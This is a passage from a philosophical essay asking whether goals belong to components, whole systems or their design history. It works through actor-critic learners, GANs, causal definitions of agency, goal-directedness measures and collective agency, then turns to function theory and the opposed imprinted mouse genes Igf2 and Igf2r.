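*Discovering Agents* also covers actor-critic methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms that pair two components much like a generator and discriminator. The actor picks an action A, which changes the state of the world, and the state determines a reward R. The critic supplies Q, a list of the reward it expects from each action, but doesn't act on the world itself.

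The actor's utility is the critic's score for the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², which reaches its maximum of zero when the score equals the actual reward, R. Neither component has the reward itself as its utility.

Suppose two actions bring rewards of 5 and 3, and the critic predicts both correctly. The actor chooses the first. The world then changes so that the first action leads to a state worth only 1. If the experimenter holds the critic's estimates at 5 and 3, the actor keeps choosing the first action, although it now brings the smaller reward, and the critic's utility drops from 0 to −16. Once the critic is free to respond, it lowers its first estimate to 1. The actor then switches to the second action because the critic's estimate has changed, not in direct response to the change in the world.

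Kenton and colleagues found this when they worked through the general case. In their map, the mechanism that produces states has an arrow to the critic but none to the actor. The actor is an agent whose utility is the critic's score, and the critic is a second agent whose utility is accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues included the example because of a problem that Christiano had raised. If you diagram the system with the critic as its only agent, a standard analysis of incentives implies that nothing in it is trying to influence the state or the reward, which is plainly wrong about the system as a whole. Kenton and colleagues traced the mistake to the diagram, which left out the actor as a second agent, and added that a proper analysis of two agents would have to capture their joint influence. They also offered a coarser diagram that omits the critic, and Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026)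 proved in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that the pair can count as one agent pursuing reward. The component view is therefore correct about the actor, but anyone who relied on it alone could miss what the actor and critic do together.

### The same test on a generator

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss GANs, but their test extends easily to one. Suppose the generator is still in training, and an experimenter swaps the photographs of faces for photographs of cats while holding the discriminator's scoring fixed. The generator goes on making faces, because it never receives the photographs. Next, the experimenter leaves the discriminator alone but reverses the scores on their way to the generator, so that a rejected picture counts as an accepted one. The generator now learns to make pictures that the discriminator rejects.

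The cuts lead to the same conclusion. The generator still responds to the scores if the experimenter stops the discriminator from using them in its own training, but it stops responding if the scores no longer depend on the generator's pictures. So the generator's utility is the score, and the photographs affect it only through the discriminator, as reward affects the actor only through the critic. In the example with three pictures, where the frozen discriminator scored A highest, replacing every photograph with C would not change the generator's best response, which is to produce only A.

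On this view, neither network's utility is "good images." The discriminator responds to the photographs directly, but its utility is its accuracy in telling real pictures from generated ones.

A critic only needs its estimates to be right and gains nothing when the actor scores badly, whereas a discriminator gains by giving the generator's pictures low scores. This difference does not affect the goal attributed to the actor or the generator. In both pairs, that goal differs from the engineers' goal because everything the component learns about the world reaches it through its partner's score, which would be true even if the partner did not oppose it at all.

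### What counts as a mechanism

The test requires the variables to be sorted into ordinary ones and mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition doesn't include a way to do this. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both that paper and *Discovering Agents*. The counterexample is another mouse, which can tell whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it. One can draw the cheese's location as a mechanism that the mouse adapts to, or as an ordinary variable that it observes before moving. The causal structure and the mouse's behaviour are the same in both drawings, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the first.

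The objection is good, but Kenton and colleagues partly answer it with the idea of repeated runs. A mechanism is something that stays fixed long enough for the system to learn about it, so what counts as a mechanism depends on a timescale and isn't entirely up to whoever draws the diagram. But someone still has to pick the timescale. In a GAN, the discriminator's parameters stay fixed during each of the generator's steps and change between them. They are clearly a mechanism if the generator trains for a few thousand steps against a frozen discriminator, but over a single step of ordinary training they look more like an input that the training program reads. The generator undergoes the same kind of update in both cases, so it would be strange if only one of them involved a goal.

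There is also a risk of attributing goals to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any variable is an agent with respect to a utility that never changes, because every policy is then equally good. They call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which rules out both a rock and a finished generator.

### Goal-directedness by degrees

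MacDermott and colleagues proposed to drop mechanisms and measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. They took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with n options it is

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log m(d) − log(1/n)]

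where d is the option the system actually takes and m(d) is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker gives to that option. The model makes each option's probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). When β is zero, the model chooses at random, and as β grows, it becomes ever more likely to choose the best option. Varying β means that a clumsy system can still count as pursuing the goal. The second logarithm is what a random guess would score, so MEG is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming the goal.

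Suppose the mouse that can sense the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model assigns that choice a probability of 80%, so its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing between two options gives log ½, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

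When MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure, MEG, on a small simulated grid, it favoured narrow goals over broad ones. They rewarded an agent for reaching any square in a target region. As they widened the region from one square to four, MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when the program could search for the best-fitting goal, MEG stayed between about 32 and 35, since the agent always headed for the nearest squares and a goal covering only those squares predicted its behaviour well. A generator trained against a frozen discriminator would probably give the same result, with "please this particular network" scoring higher than "make good images", as the component view requires.

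However, MacDermott and colleagues note that a system which reliably does as badly as possible on a utility gets the same MEG as one which does as well as possible. In the simplest GAN, the two networks' objectives are exact opposites, so by this measure the generator is exactly as goal-directed towards the discriminator's success as towards its own. MacDermott and colleagues suggest fixing this by making MEG negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

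Variety is a harder problem, and they don't discuss it. A generator that matches the photographs in the three-picture example produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Even a model that predicts these proportions exactly has an average log-probability of −1.030, against −1.099 for random guessing. So no utility that depends only on which picture comes out can give this generator a MEG above 0.069. The collapsed generator, which produces only A, gets the maximum of 1.099. By this measure, the generator that does what the engineers hoped for has almost no goal, because the formula doesn't distinguish the variety it ought to have from aimlessness. A low MEG for "good images" is therefore weak evidence that the generator wasn't pursuing them.

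*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a measure that handles lack of skill differently. It compares a system's performance with what the system could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the system did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks will build a poor tower but can still score close to 1. This measure would help distinguish a generator that can't make good images from one that can but doesn't, if someone could show that the ability survived the training that spoiled the images.

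Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such figure measures an objective property. One of their criticisms of MEG applies directly to opposed components. MEG models a single agent whose surroundings don't react to it, and they ask what happens when two mice compete for the same cheese. How well each mouse does depends on what the other decides, so judging a mouse's goal requires knowing what it believes about its rival. A mouse walking away from the cheese might be bluffing, or might just have a poor sense of smell. The computation needed to work this out quickly becomes infeasible. For a GAN, freezing the discriminator avoids the difficulty, but this measures the generator only in the condition where its output goes wrong.

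Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal is partly defined by the surroundings. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and conclude that its goal need not be fully encoded inside it. A defender of the component view would test the mouse by putting yellow wax in the maze. If it goes for the wax as readily as for the cheese, then its goal was yellow things, and the yellow things where it learned happened to be cheese. That seems the better description of this mouse, at least for predicting where it will go next.

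### Wireheading as success

If a component's goal is whatever its behaviour tracks, then a rat that stimulates its own brain all day seems to have got what it wanted. Tyre raised this worry about the fooling reading, and defenders of the component view need to address it.

People who hold this view can accept that a part pursues a goal without approving of the result, because what the part pursues and what is worth protecting are separate questions. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* makes this distinction about chocolate. Our ancestry explains why we like it, and overeating may be the consequence, but what eating chocolate means is a question for the eater's moral philosophy. Yudkowsky likes the taste, wishes it did less harm, and would be happy to see either the chocolate or his own biochemistry redesigned, but knowing how taste buds work doesn't determine which to change. Similarly,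 knowing that the generator's goal was a high score doesn't settle whether anyone should want it to get one.

The view doesn't imply that pleasure is a person's goal, either. The brain's reward circuitry is only one part of a person, and the person may not plan around what it tracks. One could test this by telling someone that an electrode would give them more pleasure than anything in their life and seeing whether they book the operation. Many people wouldn't. But Kenton and colleagues allow a system to learn about changed consequences either by being told or through repeated trials, and the rats learned through trials. A person who tried the electrode first might well keep stimulating themselves, as the rats did. The test could then attribute one goal to a person who had only been told about the electrode and another to the same person after a week of using it, and it gives no reason to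 prefer either.

The two questions are easy to keep apart for a generator. It is harder with people, because on many accounts of a good life, getting what you want is part of what makes it good. Anyone who accepts such an account has to decide which part of a person has the wants that count, and they can't learn that from how each part responds when the effects of its actions change.

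## The view that the goal belongs to the whole system

People who build actor-critic systems usually describe these systems as trying to get reward, and this description predicts their behaviour well. If an engineer moves the reward, the system learns to pursue it in the new location. Yet neither the actor nor the critic has reward as its utility. On the whole-system view, the goal of getting reward belongs to the actor and critic together. By the same reasoning, "making good images" could be a goal of the generator, the discriminator and the photographs together, even if none of them has it alone.

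The incentive analysis that Christiano questioned uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In this analysis, an agent has an incentive to control something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. If the critic is the only agent, the path runs from its estimates to its accuracy and includes neither the state nor the reward. In Kenton and colleagues' coarser diagram, the path runs from the action to the state to the reward, so the analysis finds the incentives an observer would expect. But as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, the earlier paper gave no argument that the coarser diagram is legitimate.

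### When two agents count as one

Jørgensen and colleagues call a group a collective agent if treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of one objective successfully predicts what it does. This standard is fairly modest, since it does not require the group to have motivational states distinct from those of its members. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on a richer idea from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit when it suggests that AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, that do have such states.

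The predictions have to hold when someone changes how the system works. Causal abstraction is the tool for checking this. An analyst takes a detailed causal model and a simpler one, makes corresponding changes in both, and compares the results. If the results agree for every change in the detailed model that can be translated into the simpler one, the simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one.

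The comparison needs a value mapping, which translates what happens, and an intervention mapping, which translates changes to how things work. Suppose a detailed model of a café tracks every order, while a simple one tracks only the average price and the day's takings. The value mapping adds up the orders to get the takings. The intervention mapping turns "charge 50p more for a latte" into a rise in the average price. If charging more for tea translates into the same rise but affects the takings differently, the simple model isn't faithful.

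*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes three ways to simplify a detailed model: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of the same variable. The coarser actor-critic diagram drops the critic, which is allowed only if the remaining model still gives the right answers.

In Proposition 17 of their paper, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an actor and an accurate critic together make the same choices as a single agent that maximises reward, whatever the probabilities are. Suppose a robot can turn left or right. Turning left takes it to the kitchen 20% of the time and turning right does so 90% of the time, and otherwise it ends up in the hall. It receives a reward with probability 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.1 in the hall. The critic estimates the expected reward as 0.24 for turning left and 0.73 for turning right, so the actor turns right. If someone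 swaps the two rooms' rewards, the estimates become 0.66 and 0.17, and the actor turns left. A single reward-maximising agent would make the same choice in each case. Jørgensen and colleagues also show that the single-agent model is a strong abstraction, meaning that every change one can make in it corresponds to some change in the detailed model of the actor and critic.

The result holds only if the critic's estimates have fully adjusted after each change. When an experimenter holds those estimates fixed, the actor no longer behaves like a reward-maximiser. This limits what the proposition establishes about the actor and critic together, but it doesn't refute the proposition, because the simple model leaves out the critic and so cannot represent the experimenter's intervention.

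Proposition 16 shows that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in a strong abstraction if every part follows a fixed policy whatever happens elsewhere, because fixed parts don't supply the difference in behaviour that a non-trivial agent needs. The proof also requires the simple model to distinguish all the situations that the group responds to. Suppose a doorman always admits members and turns everyone else away. His rate of admission will rise on a night when a larger share of the visitors are members, and he will seem to have changed his policy if the model records only that somebody came to the door.

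It follows that two networks with fixed parameters can't together form an agent that adapts. The proposition doesn't cover a pair in which one network is fixed and the other is still learning, which is the case that matters for Tyre's puzzle.

A group whose members share an objective doesn't necessarily count as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Once both have chosen 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent choosing both numbers would always get the payoff of 2, so the two agents fail the test. They would pass if each chose on the assumption that the other would adapt. The actor and critic pass despite having different objectives, so conflict between a generator and a discriminator doesn't by itself prevent them from having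 a joint goal.

### Countries as agents

People routinely say that a country wants something, even though its citizens disagree. Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to study when describing countries this way gives good predictions. Five countries, with 1,000 citizens between them, each voted on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefited from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and was harmed by the world total. The simulation then reduced individual citizens' preference for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium.

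The simple model replaced each country's citizens with a single agent whose utility had the same form as theirs:

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

Here q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D are numbers that describe the country. A neural network learned the intervention mapping, which turned changes in citizens' tastes into changes in the countries' utilities. It trained on 1,000 sets of changes and was tested on another 500. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would have occurred without any change. Errors are mean absolute errors summed over the five countries.

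| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under VCG, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report truthfully, and the country picks the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. The sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so each country is exactly the kind of agent that the simple model assumes. The small remaining error comes from imperfect learning. The median rule doesn't guarantee this, but the model still did well.

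Under the random dictator rule, each country draws one citizen by lot and adopts that citizen's preferences. The same tax can then lead to very different pollution levels depending on who is drawn, but the simple model has to predict a single level for each country. The country as a whole has no stable objective, because the objective in each draw belongs to the citizen who is drawn.

The success with median voting is weaker evidence than it looks. In equilibrium, a country's pollution is q = α/2 − δQ, where α is A/B and δ is D/B, so α = 2(q + δQ). For any five pollution levels, some choice of the five α values therefore reproduces them exactly. The neural network sets these values using the changes for all 1,000 citizens. With enough flexibility and data, it could match any rule that produces definite outcomes, including one under which each country copied its neighbour's vote. A stricter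 test would let each country's utility depend only on what happened to its own citizens, then check whether the country responded to foreign pollution as the formula requires. The VCG result doesn't have this problem because it follows from the algebra.

### The generator and discriminator as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues don't apply their test to a GAN, so what follows extends their argument. The detailed model contains the photographs, the generator and the discriminator, with each network playing a best response to the other. The simple model has no discriminator and only one agent, which chooses how often each picture appears so as to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the photographs. Both mappings leave the photographs and the generated pictures unchanged.

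The agent's action has to be choosing a whole set of proportions for its pictures. If it chose one picture at a time and its utility depended only on that picture, it would have no reason to prefer a varied output to endless copies of one favourite. There is a precedent in the actor-critic model, where the critic's action is a whole list of estimates.

If an engineer replaces the photographs, the equilibrium in the detailed model changes too, so the generator ends up matching the new photographs. A single agent that minimised the divergence would also match them. The two models therefore agree for any replacement.

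They also agree when the generator can't produce every picture. Suppose A, B and C make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the photographs, and the generator can't produce C. The pair settles with A at 0.625 and B at 0.375, because both then score 0.444 and the generator gains nothing by shifting output between them. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence here gives the same proportions. Minimising the squared differences between the proportions would give 0.6 and 0.4 instead, so this case provides some evidence about which kind of mismatch the pair reduces.

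The agreement ends when the engineer freezes the discriminator. The table shows what happens if its scores stay at 0.714, 0.5 and 0.286, as in the earlier example.

| Change | Where the generator's output settles (A, B, C) | Prediction of the single-agent model |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs, in proportions 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
| Generator can't produce C | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |
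| Frozen discriminator | 1, 0, 0 | None, or 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 if freezing counts as no change |
| Frozen discriminator and the new photographs | 1, 0, 0 | None, or 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 if freezing counts as no change |

The single-agent model still technically passes the test, because the definition allows an intervention mapping to leave some changes untranslated, including freezing the discriminator, which the simple model doesn't contain. This is reasonable up to a point. A married couple may act as one buyer in every shop until they divorce, and we would still have been right to treat them as one buyer before then. But Tyre's question is about what happens when the parts stop acting as one.

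One could instead translate freezing as a change in what the agent wants, from wanting to match the photographs to wanting only A, just as the voting model translates a tax into a change in a country's utility. That gives the right prediction, but the new objective is the one the component view attributes to the generator, and the analyst has to look at the frozen scores to identify it.

Neither view predicts better in every case. While the discriminator keeps up with the generator, the single-agent model can predict the pictures from the photographs alone. The component view also works when the discriminator is frozen, but it needs a description of the discriminator at every stage to predict the pictures. Someone who expects the opposition to continue therefore has good reason to treat the pair as one agent, but someone deciding whether to switch the opposition off does not.

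Even with a learning discriminator, the argument covers only pairs that reach equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues say that their models don't capture learning, including cases where the agents cycle. An ordinary GAN can cycle: Metz and colleagues trained one whose generator kept moving from one cluster of data to the next. A single agent minimising the divergence would have no reason to leave a cluster it had covered.

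### Systems without a separate optimiser

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) takes the whole-system view further by looking at physical systems without first dividing them into an agent and its surroundings. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting arrangements towards a much smaller target set, despite disturbances. A team of builders and their materials qualify, because the builders will rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down. Billiard balls rolling around a table don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest.

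A tree grows towards its full size and can recover from being cut down to the stump. Flint argues that no part of the tree is optimising the rest, whereas when a robot carries a vase, the robot does the optimising and the vase gets moved. Even the tree's DNA depends on the machinery of the cell and on the tree's supply of water and energy.

Flint uses the same idea to answer a question from Daniel Filan, who asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, given that the person would earn nothing without it. The person and the economy together tend towards a high bank balance, and the liver is necessary for this. Flint says there is no answer to whether the liver itself is optimising for money, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

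A GAN near equilibrium fits Flint's definition quite well. If someone slightly disturbs the generator, continued training brings it back towards matching the photographs, at least under the conditions in Nagarajan and Kolter's proof. Each network also helps shape the other, so it's hard to pick out one as the optimiser and the other as the thing it optimises. However, the pair doesn't recover if someone freezes the discriminator.

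Unlike a liver, which works the same way when wages change, a generator in training changes its output when the scores change. This is a reason to attribute a goal to the generator itself, even if the pair also has one. Flint is right that some questions about parts have no answer, but whether the generator has its own goal may well be answerable.

A review published with the essay objects that the definition leaves out learning. The reviewer thinks an agent should be able to steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without this requirement, a pandemic and runaway global warming would count as optimising systems alongside AI, although they call for very different responses. The GAN meets this requirement better than a ball rolling into a valley does, since the same untrained generator and discriminator will learn to produce faces or cats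 depending on the training photographs. The reviewer also objects that a set of targets distinguishes only success from failure, while a utility can rank outcomes as better or worse. The divergence provides such a scale for the GAN.

Ordinary software offers another reason to look beyond the part. Suppose a warehouse robot has a routine for planning how to pick up boxes, and every plan begins by switching on the lights. The routine does its job badly if the robot works by touch and another part of the program is meant to save electricity, but it does its job well if another part uses a camera to check for people nearby. The routine's code may be identical in both robots, because the standard for judging it lies in the code that calls it and uses its plans.

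An engineer can usually trace such a standard upwards, from the routine to whatever called it, until the purpose of the whole program is reasonably clear. This works less well for a GAN. The same program trains both networks, but it adjusts the generator to lower V and the discriminator to raise it, so tracing the generator's job upwards leads to two conflicting objectives rather than a single goal of producing good pictures. The software example supports the claim that a part's job can depend on the rest of the system, but it doesn't establish that an opposed pair has a single job.

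### Where to stop adding parts

If the goal extends to the discriminator because the generator depends on it, it seems the goal should also extend to the photographs, the engineer who collected them, the power station that runs the computers, and so on. The whole-system view therefore risks attributing every goal to the entire world. Flint's money-making system already includes the whole economy. Flint says the universe as a whole barely counts as an optimising system, because nearly all its possible arrangements are already close to maximum disorder, so the target is hardly smaller than the starting set. But this doesn't exclude the many systems that are larger than a pair of networks and smaller than the universe.

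*Defining optimization* raises the related worry that one can take anything that happens and declare that exact outcome to be what the system was optimising for. Such a description is useless because it is never wrong. The essay doesn't treat this as a serious challenge, but it says a good definition should deal with it.

The best reply is that enlarging a system is justified only if it improves predictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares centres of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of a sphere defined by all the socks he has ever lost. Both are well-defined points, but only centres of gravity are useful to science. Adding the photographs to the two networks improves predictions because different photographs would change what the pair learns to produce. Adding the power station doesn't, because any other supplier of electricity would leave the pictures the same. The generator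 network depends on the power station as much as on the photographs, so dependence can't be the test for what to include.

This reply works only if analysts can't produce good predictions just by choosing a convenient translation between models. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on how one chooses to match their variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random, untrained parameters to an algorithm for a grammatical task. Jørgensen and colleagues place few formal limits on their intervention mappings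 and leave further restrictions to the context, so the same danger applies to groups of agents.

Simple translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also has a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing. If a translation combines this idle neuron with the part of the model that controls the verb, the model will appear to choose the verb by gender. The paper reports similar false features in real language models, found using only linear translations, and concludes that matching behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient.

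A group could mislead an analyst in the same way. Suppose a committee has a clerk who records the weather and a chair who sets the budget without looking at the clerk's notes. A model that combined the notes and the chair's decision in one variable could make it seem that the committee budgets according to the weather. The actor-critic proof and its extension to GANs are much less prone to this error than the learned mapping in the voting simulation, because their translations don't alter the variables they keep.

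How much to include in the system can also depend on the period one wants to predict. During a single training run, the photographs stay the same, so adding the engineer to the system makes no difference. Over several months, she may notice that the generator has begun to reproduce watermarks, and she may remove the photographs that contain them. She is then responding to the generator's output much as the discriminator does, only more slowly, and predicting next year's pictures requires knowing what kind of pictures she wants.

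## The view that the goal comes from selection or design

The engineer who removes the watermarked photographs also decides which generators to keep. Some philosophers would use decisions like hers to determine what the generator is for. On their view, a part's purpose is the effect that explains why someone, or some process, kept it, and the part has that purpose even while doing something else.

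The philosopher Larry Wright gave the idea its modern form in 1973. He proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. For example, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound. Animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, while the thumping made no difference, so the function of hearts is to pump blood.

Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose gas hose springs a leak. The leak persists because the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. By Wright's formula, the leak has the function of knocking out scientists. Ruth Millikan ruled out such cases by requiring a history of copying: a thing has the function of producing an effect if it descends from earlier things of its kind that produced that effect, and their producing it helps explain why there are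 still copies. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defended a similar definition for biology, in which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Philosophers call these selected-effects theories, and they can cover design as well as natural selection. According to Garson's *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2020), the French philosopher Edmond Goblot already counted both natural selection and intelligent design as selection in the early twentieth century.

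The theory is attractive mainly because it makes sense of malfunction. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it defective. If we knew only what it was doing now, we could describe it as muscle at rest, but we would have no grounds for thinking anything had gone wrong.

### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's example is an American drinks machine with a device that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state that he calls Q. Some metal slugs do too, and then we say the device has made a mistake, although physically it has done the same thing both times. It counts as a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because of what its makers and owners use it for.

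Now someone ships the machine to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 came from the same metal stock as American quarters, and vending machines accepted both. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, it works well there as a quarter-balboa detector, and it now makes a mistake when it accepts an American quarter.

Following Millikan, Dennett thinks the reason the machine is in Panama determines when it changes from a quarter detector to a balboa detector. If the local Pepsi franchise holder chose it because it recognises balboas, then the first balboa it accepts is a correct identification, even if its internal counter still shows ten years' worth of quarters. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing. If the owner then notices that it is useful and keeps it, it is a balboa detector from then on.

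Most of the philosophers Dennett was arguing with would accept all this about a vending machine, but he applies it to people too. Natural selection kept our organs and brain mechanisms for some of their effects, much as the franchise holder kept the device, so he concludes that the meaning of our thoughts also depends on history and use, and that we have no special authority about it. Where the evidence supports two interpretations equally well, he thinks there is no further fact about which is right. Jerry Fodor and John Searle, among others, held that people differ from machines here, and that a person who takes an animal for a horse really does have a thought about horses, regardless of which interpretation is convenient. The vending machine example can be applied to a generator without settling this dispute, because both are artefacts.

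### The thermostat and its makers

Kenton and colleagues use an even simpler artefact, a thermostat. Suppose someone alters its heater so that the heater cools the room. If the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the thermostat switches the heater on. The room gets colder, so the heater stays on. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a thermostat that switched the other way. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

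This view is close to the selected-effects theory, but the two differ about what has the goal. Kenton and colleagues attribute it to a larger system that includes the designers. On the selected-effects theory, the thermostat itself has the function of keeping the room at 20 degrees, and it fails to perform that function as the room freezes. Kenton and colleagues' test also depends on what the designers would have done, whereas the selected-effects theory depends on what the designers or their customers actually kept thermostats for.

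### Two genes with opposite effects

Genomic imprinting in mammals is a better comparison for the generator than the coin detector or the thermostat, neither of which has an opponent. Mammals inherit two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and usually use both about equally. But for some genes, called imprinted genes, a copy's activity depends on which parent it came from.

Two imprinted genes have opposing effects in the mouse fetus. *Igf2* makes IGF2, a protein that promotes growth, and the copy that matters is the father's. *Igf2r* makes a receptor that binds IGF2 and can send it to be broken down, and only the mother's copy is active. Sandovici, Georgopoulou and colleagues (2022) note in *The imprinted Igf2-Igf2r axis is critical for matching placental microvasculature expansion* that only a minority of people show this pattern for the receptor gene.

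The kinship theory, the best-known explanation of imprinting, starts from the fact that when a fetus takes more from its mother to grow, it leaves less for her later young. Haig (2004), in *Genomic imprinting and kinship*, explains that this affects the two copies of a gene differently because they have different chances of being present in the mother and her later young.

Suppose some extra growth gives a fetus b more surviving offspring and gives its mother's later young c fewer in total. The copy of a gene that the fetus inherited from its mother has a one-half chance of being in each of those later young, so selection acting through that copy favours the extra growth if b > c/2. The paternal copy has the same chance, but only in young with the same father. If they make up a fraction s of the later young, the condition becomes b > sc/2. With b = 1, c = 3 and s = 1/3, the thresholds are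 1.5 for the maternal copy and 0.5 for the paternal one, so selection favours the extra growth through the paternal copy and opposes it through the maternal one. Haig (1997), in *Parental antagonism, relatedness asymmetries, and genomic imprinting*, calls such effects parentally antagonistic. If the mother only ever mates with one male, s is 1 and the conflict disappears.

The same reasoning explains why one copy falls silent. Suppose that selection on the father's copy favours a total output of 100 units of growth factor, selection on the mother's copy favours a total of 80, and each copy starts at 45. Mutations that cut the maternal copy's output to 35 bring the total down to 80. The paternal copy's output then rises to 65, the maternal copy's falls to 15, and the paternal copy's rises to 85. Because 85 already exceeds 80, the maternal copy's output falls to zero, and the paternal copy's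 settles at 100. *Retrotransposon gag-like 1 (RTL1) and the molecular evolution of self-targeting imprinted microRNAs* summarises models in which this kind of outcome is the unbeatable strategy. For a gene that restrains growth, the father's copy goes silent instead. Wilkins and Haig (2001), in *Genomic imprinting of two antagonistic loci*, found the same pattern when they modelled a growth factor and a growth suppressor evolving together.

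Researchers have disabled the mouse genes separately and together. The birth weights below are from *Phenotypes associated with this allele*, a Mouse Genome Informatics database entry on a disabled form of *Igf2r*. *Igf1r* encodes another receptor, through which IGF2 promotes growth.

| Active genes disabled | Birth weight (% of normal) |
|---|---|
| *Igf2* | 61.5 |
| *Igf2r* | 140 |
| *Igf2* and *Igf2r* | 73.8 |
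| *Igf1r* | 45.9 |
| *Igf1r* and *Igf2r* | 109 |

Disabling a silent copy of a gene does no such damage. In *Loss of the imprinted IGF2/cation-independent mannose 6-phosphate receptor results in fetal overgrowth*, Lau, Stewart and colleagues found that mice that inherited a broken *Igf2r* from their father, whose copy is usually silent, developed normally, while most of those that inherited it from their mother died around birth.

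Disabling both genes doesn't restore normal size. The double mutants weigh 73.8% of normal, and the database gives the same figure for mice with no working copy of *Igf2* from either parent. If the receptor limited growth only by removing IGF2, losing it would make no difference in a mouse without IGF2, and the double mutants would weigh 61.5% of normal. So the receptor probably also restrains growth in some other way.

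### Whether normal size is anyone's goal

If the kinship theory is right, *Igf2* is for increasing growth, *Igf2r* is for limiting it, and neither is for producing a mouse of normal size. A mouse is of normal size roughly when the two genes' effects balance, much as a GAN produces good images when its two networks balance.

It doesn't follow that *Igf2* is for making pups 40% heavier. Most pups that large die without passing the gene on. Selection has long acted on *Igf2* in mice with a working receptor, where the advantage lay in being somewhat larger than selection through maternal copies would favour. Millikan uses the term "Normal conditions" for the circumstances that help explain how a thing's ancestors performed its function. Water is a Normal condition for gills, and a working *Igf2r* is one for *Igf2*. An opposing part can therefore be necessary for a component to perform its function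 without being part of that function. Neither of Tyre's readings allows for this.

A normal, intermediate size may still be close to the best outcome for much of the mouse's genome, though the birth weights can't confirm that. Most genes aren't imprinted, so selection acts on them through both parents' copies. In the example with b = 1, the threshold for such a gene is the average of 1.5 and 0.5, which is 1, so selection on it would neither favour nor oppose the extra growth.

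The two opposed genes also cooperate. Sandovici and colleagues deleted the father's copy of *Igf2* in the fetus, including the fetal blood vessels of the placenta, but left it intact in the rest of the placenta. In late pregnancy, the layer of the placenta that exchanges nutrients failed to expand properly, and even the parts of it that didn't come from the fetus were too small. IGF2 produced some of its effects on the blood vessels through the receptor that opposes its effect on growth. Selection may therefore have kept the pair partly because it helps match the placenta to the fetus, but the experiment can't establish why the genes spread, since it only shows what they do now.

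The mice without *Igf1r* and *Igf2r* show that judging function by the result can be misleading. They are close to normal size, although they lack two receptors that each have a large effect on growth. Mouse Genome Informatics records normal birth weight and survival for mice with the same two genes disabled and a slightly different ancestry, but the females don't care for their newborn young.

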